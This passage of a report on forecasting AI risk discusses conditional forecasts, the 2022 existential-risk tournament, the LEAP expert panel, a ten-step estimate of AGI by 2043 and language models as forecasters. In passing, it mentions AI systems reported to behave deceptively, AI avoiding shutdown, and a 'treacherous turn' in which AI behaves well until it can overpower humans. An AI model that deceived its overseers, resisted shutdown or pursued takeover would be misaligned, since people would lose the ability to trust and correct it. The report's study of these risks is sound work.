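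A question can resolve yes before its deadline, and the one about deception probably has. It requires only that a leading AI company publicly report that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, and companies have done so. The superforecasters had said that they would multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction by 3.2 on average if this happened, and the experts by 1.1. A few large answers probably account for the 3.2, since three-quarters of the superforecasters' answers across all the institute's 2030 questions were 1.5 or less.

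An event can surprise most forecasters and still be uninformative about the outcome they disagree on. The disagreement study asked about AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The median probability was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics, but neither group had expected the event to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if it happened and 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

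McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for new estimates as the questions resolve, beginning in 2030. Asking about deception sooner would be worthwhile. The public has also been able to record conditional forecasts since August 2024 through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs four of the most informative events with extinction by 2100. The evidence on whether forecasters update as they say they will is indirect until someone compares such forecasts with later estimates from the same people.

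### Can people predict their own updates?

The superforecasters' two rounds of answers, about two months apart, give some reason for doubt. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's scores in the two rounds was only 0.03. In the first round, every respondent's answers implied that a steady doubling of revenue from deep learning would not change their estimate of the chance of extinction. In the later round, this was the second most informative 2030 question. The forecasters had one minute per question the first time and about 20 the second, and the wording of some questions changed, so comparing the rounds isn't a pure test of consistency. It does show that quick answers are a poor way to choose events.

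For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, but this is probably inflated because one person gave the event with a million deaths a very high score both times, and a single extreme pair of answers can produce a high correlation. For the questions that scored low in both rounds, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

Many forecasters also initially gave probabilities that contradicted each other. For example, someone might put extinction at 1%, an event at 20%, and extinction given that event at 10%. The probability of both the event and extinction would then be 2%, which is impossible if the total probability of extinction is 1%. The survey software detected such contradictions and prompted people to revise their answers, but an answer can pass this check and still be a bad prediction of what the person will later think.

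The surveys didn't ask participants for their estimates if an event didn't happen. The researchers calculated these from the other three answers. The same calculation for event X gives (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.05. Much of the expected agreement from the METR question comes from the case in which METR finds nothing, so it depends on a reduction that participants never stated directly. People may not notice when a deadline passes without the event happening. Someone who would go to 30% if X happened but stay at 10% if it didn't should already have an estimate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

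Even a careful forecaster can have good reason to update differently from how they said they would, because the actual event will include details that the question left out. Rosenberg and colleagues note that when asked about an AI that avoids being shut down, a person who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a machine resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures something that only technically counts. Similarly, a question about AI deception might be settled by a report of either a contrived test or a serious incident. A tree could give these cases separate branches, which would make the predicted updates easier to check but would require estimating more probabilities.

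Estimates also change for reasons that aren't in the tree. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who rated the combinations roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, before any of the institute's questions had come due. McCaslin and colleagues say that news during those months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios could explain the increases. In the disagreement study, six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

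## AI forecasts checked against events

Most of the probabilities in the models described so far are people's judgements about events decades away. The same kinds of people, and sometimes the same individuals, have also predicted AI developments a few years ahead. Enough of those predictions have now reached their dates for researchers to score them.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared error from the previous section averaged over a set of questions. Suppose two people forecast the same three events, and only the first one happens.

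| | First event | Second event | Third event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 30% | 10% | 0.047 |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0.160 |

On the Brier score, a perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

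Two people's Brier scores are comparable only if their questions were equally hard. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in tournaments and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, but warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, so the result of one question is almost no evidence of which forecast was better.

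### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute reverses these numbers, but its table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.) Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

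The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they earned more the more accurate these predictions were.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
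| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the risk of extinction by then is about eight times the superforecasters'. Sceptical teams argued that millions of people live in remote places that an AI would gain little by attacking, and that people would not let AI run critical systems. Others answered that people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

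*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* online. They remembered hastily written notes, and waiting so long for replies that they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

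About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 12% forecast is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

### Four results that surprised both groups

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

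| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The two Olympiad figures, treated as single forecasts, have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One miss is weak evidence, but both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

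The four results are not separate pieces of evidence in the experts' favour, because all four depended on the same general advance in language models. Someone who underestimated that advance would get all four wrong through one mistake. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the superforecasters' probability. These ratios would multiply to about 65 if the questions were independent, but because they are not, the true weight of the evidence is much closer to that of a single question.

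The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

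Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But as individuals, they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

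The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the institute could not use accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose views of long-term risk to trust. A real link would be hard to detect with 38 questions, especially when a forecaster could get many of them right by predicting that nothing would change.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds a similar pattern in a separate survey about AI benchmarks in 2025. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, for example, argues that human-level AI is several decades away, largely because he considers benchmarks a weaker sign of real progress than Eli Lifland does.

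### What the newer panel expects

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The respondents in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics.

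The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expected date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

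The panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 had risen since the previous summer. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

One of the panel's forecasts could be compared with a real result before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% reliability, in hours of a human expert's time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

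Higher expectations of AI have not clearly come with higher estimates of its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The tournament's AI experts had put it at 0.35% and 5%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a similar definition of catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of the world's population. The two panels consist of different people, so the lower figure for 2050 doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

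The superforecasters' answers show how a change in one step should affect the total. After the 2022 tournament, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. A single person who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. The 2026 panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. Anyone who still accepted the 1% estimate should therefore put the probability of extinction at 0.4% or more. This check is rough because the panels differ and the 2022 definition of AGI included physical work.

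### How wording changes the answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116.

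An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice the contradiction. Thinking of particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. The choice of wording would have a large effect on a model. If the first step of an argument is that such AI becomes possible by 2070, one wording puts the probability of that step above 50% and the other puts it below.

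Estimates of small probabilities are even less stable. In a public survey linked to the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One participant in the online discussion suggested that people who see percentages think of numbers between 1 and 99. The examples shown with the question may also have affected the answers. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, which is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could greatly change a 3% estimate.

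Researchers can also misread a question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first LEAP report because one question had asked panellists to predict the panel's later answers, but the institute had presented the results as the chances of different scenarios. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario isn't giving that scenario a 30% chance of being the panel's verdict. Readers discussed the error under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

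### Ten steps to 2043

A forecast built from a chain of probabilities can be tested before its conclusion if some of the steps come early. A good example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, and do them at roughly human cost or less. They also require it to be in large-scale use by 2043. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

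| Step, by 2043 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | All steps so far | Evidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | Favourable |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Favourable in some fields |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Favourable |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% | Unsettled |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% | Favourable |
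| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% | None so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% | None so far |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.4% | None so far |

(The last column is a judgement about late 2026, and "none so far" means that no such derailment has happened yet.)

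Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI algorithms still lacked something fundamental. They pointed to disappointing results in walking robots, self-driving cars, radiology and attempts to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, and to the unreliability of GPT-4. That evidence is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's figures are especially relevant to the concern about reliability because they require agents to succeed 80% of the time. Even so, nobody can say that the right algorithms have been found, because the paper gives no test for them short of building the AGI.

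The step on learning speed starts from the 20 to 30 years that people take to learn a complex job, mostly by trying things one after another and seeing what happens. An AI chef that had to taste each soufflé before baking the next would learn no faster than a human chef. An AGI that learned this way would not be ready until long after 2043, so developers would need simulations, huge records of people at work, or many copies practising in parallel. They have since found such methods for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. That success is weaker evidence about work whose results take months to appear, such as managing people.

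The running-cost condition has the lowest probability of the ten, and that probability depends mostly on an uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second. Renting that much computing power on 2023 hardware would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times cheaper in 15 years, so nearly all of the remaining cost reduction would have to come from AGI that needs much less computation than a brain.

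Their figure is near the top of a range that Carlsmith published earlier, from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. At the bottom of that range, the same hardware would cost $2.50 an hour, and the step would need no progress. They chose the high end partly because, in one experiment, it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real neuron. But an AI need not copy neurons to do their work. Companies now sell agents that do hours of skilled programming for far less than $250,000 an hour, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. This doesn't settle what an AI that could do nearly every job would cost, but a probability of 16% looks too low.

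AGI that costs less to run would also need fewer chips, so evidence about running costs affects both the cost step and the chip production step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that production would be easy if the world needed 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Supply has also been growing fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

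There has been little change in the other steps. Robots have improved, but nobody yet sells a cheap one that can do most physical jobs. No derailment has happened so far, but this is weak evidence that none will, because only about 3.5 of the 19.5 years have passed. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all five derailments would have risen from 38% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches, which would make the early years without a derailment even weaker evidence.

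Raising the first three steps to 90%, 80% and 60%, figures invented for illustration, increases the total from 0.4% to 4.5%. Also raising chip production to 80% brings it to 7.8%, almost 20 times the original estimate. The estimate of less than 1% was therefore not robust to three years of news. But even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would limit the total to 10.4%. Anyone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is more likely than that has to dispute the figures for robots, chips or derailments, and progress in language models is much weaker evidence about those.

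LEAP's experts seem far more optimistic, with median answers that imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since LEAP leaves out physical work and requires only that the system be on sale. Removing robots and mass production from the chain raises its total from 0.4% to 1.4%. With the invented figures for the first three steps, the total becomes 16%.

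Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but say they made each one properly conditional. They assume, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. Critics replied that AI would speed up the later steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an online discussion of the paper, answers that an AGI can't help build the computers needed to train it, though its less capable predecessors can. Those predecessors now write much of the software in AI research, so this answer is a weaker defence of the estimate than it was in 2023.

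Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, had won prizes in several forecasting competitions and had taken part in the 2022 tournament. His strong record is a reason to take the chain seriously, but it came from questions that resolved within a few years, and the estimates for the early steps were still too pessimistic.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models could supply the probabilities if human forecasters are scarce and expensive, as they did for most of SaferAI's cybercrime networks. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well these models predict real events. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as records of conflicts and share prices. New questions arrive continuously, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training.

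The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, equivalent to missing by about 28 and 32 percentage points, respectively, on every question. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap in Brier scores at 0.017, and the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

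One weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of questions they never saw. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment had already objected to relying on one old human baseline and on short-term questions with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but both objections are reasonable.

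Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

Trees and networks need conditional probabilities, and the evidence on AI forecasts of these is less favourable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that language models did significantly worse on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" and seemed not to fully understand the condition. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. An influence diagram also needs the effect of *making* X happen, which is harder to estimate, and a model that has learned only which events tend to occur together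 may get it wrong.

One advantage of language models for testing risk models is that developers can restrict them to information from before a certain date, have them forecast events that have since occurred, then change their instructions and try again. An AI trained only on material from before 2022 could build a network without knowing what happened afterwards, which a person today can't do, and researchers could immediately score the network against those events. They would have to make sure that no later information had leaked in.

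The institute also has language models forecast catastrophic risks, on a public dashboard launched in September 2026. Even if the models match superforecasters on questions about elections and share prices, accuracy on those questions doesn't show that either group is right about catastrophe.

### Events that happen once or never

Predictions that resolve within a few years can expose bad habits, such as overconfidence or a tendency to underestimate AI, and can test the early steps of an argument. But even the best forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they look. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Most models of AI risk cover decades, a far longer period than the study tested.

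Even the final outcome would hardly settle the disagreement in the tournament. If we start with even odds on whether the superforecasters' 2.13% or the experts' 12% is the right probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, reaching 2100 without one would raise the probability that the superforecasters were right only to 53%, because both groups thought this the likely result. Reaching 2030 without one would change it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A catastrophe would raise the probability that the experts were right to 85%, though nobody would be alive to learn this if it caused human extinction.

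Forecasters' small probabilities can be tested when there are many comparable events. If one forecaster gives each of 60 independent events a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 5% chance, and none happens, the result favours the first forecaster by about 20 to 1. This is a good reason to collect forecasts of smaller accidents, as LEAP has begun to do. Applying the results to catastrophes assumes that large accidents have the same causes as small ones. Someone who expects a treacherous turn would reject that assumption, because in that scenario the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to overcome human opposition.

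Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for events to happen, but it measures knowledge of other people's opinions. In the tournament, those who predicted others' forecasts best also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other. If a group shares a mistaken view, forecasters can score well by knowing that view and repeating it.

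Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when a wrong forecast is unlikely to embarrass them soon. The pattern could also arise if these forecasters sincerely believe that the danger begins only once AI surpasses humans, because they would then have no reason to predict unusual events earlier.

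The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts' view of timelines by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1 to one. Neither result would be much evidence about whether people could control such a system. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions already considered advanced AI likely by 2070, and their low estimate of the probability of catastrophe came from the later steps.
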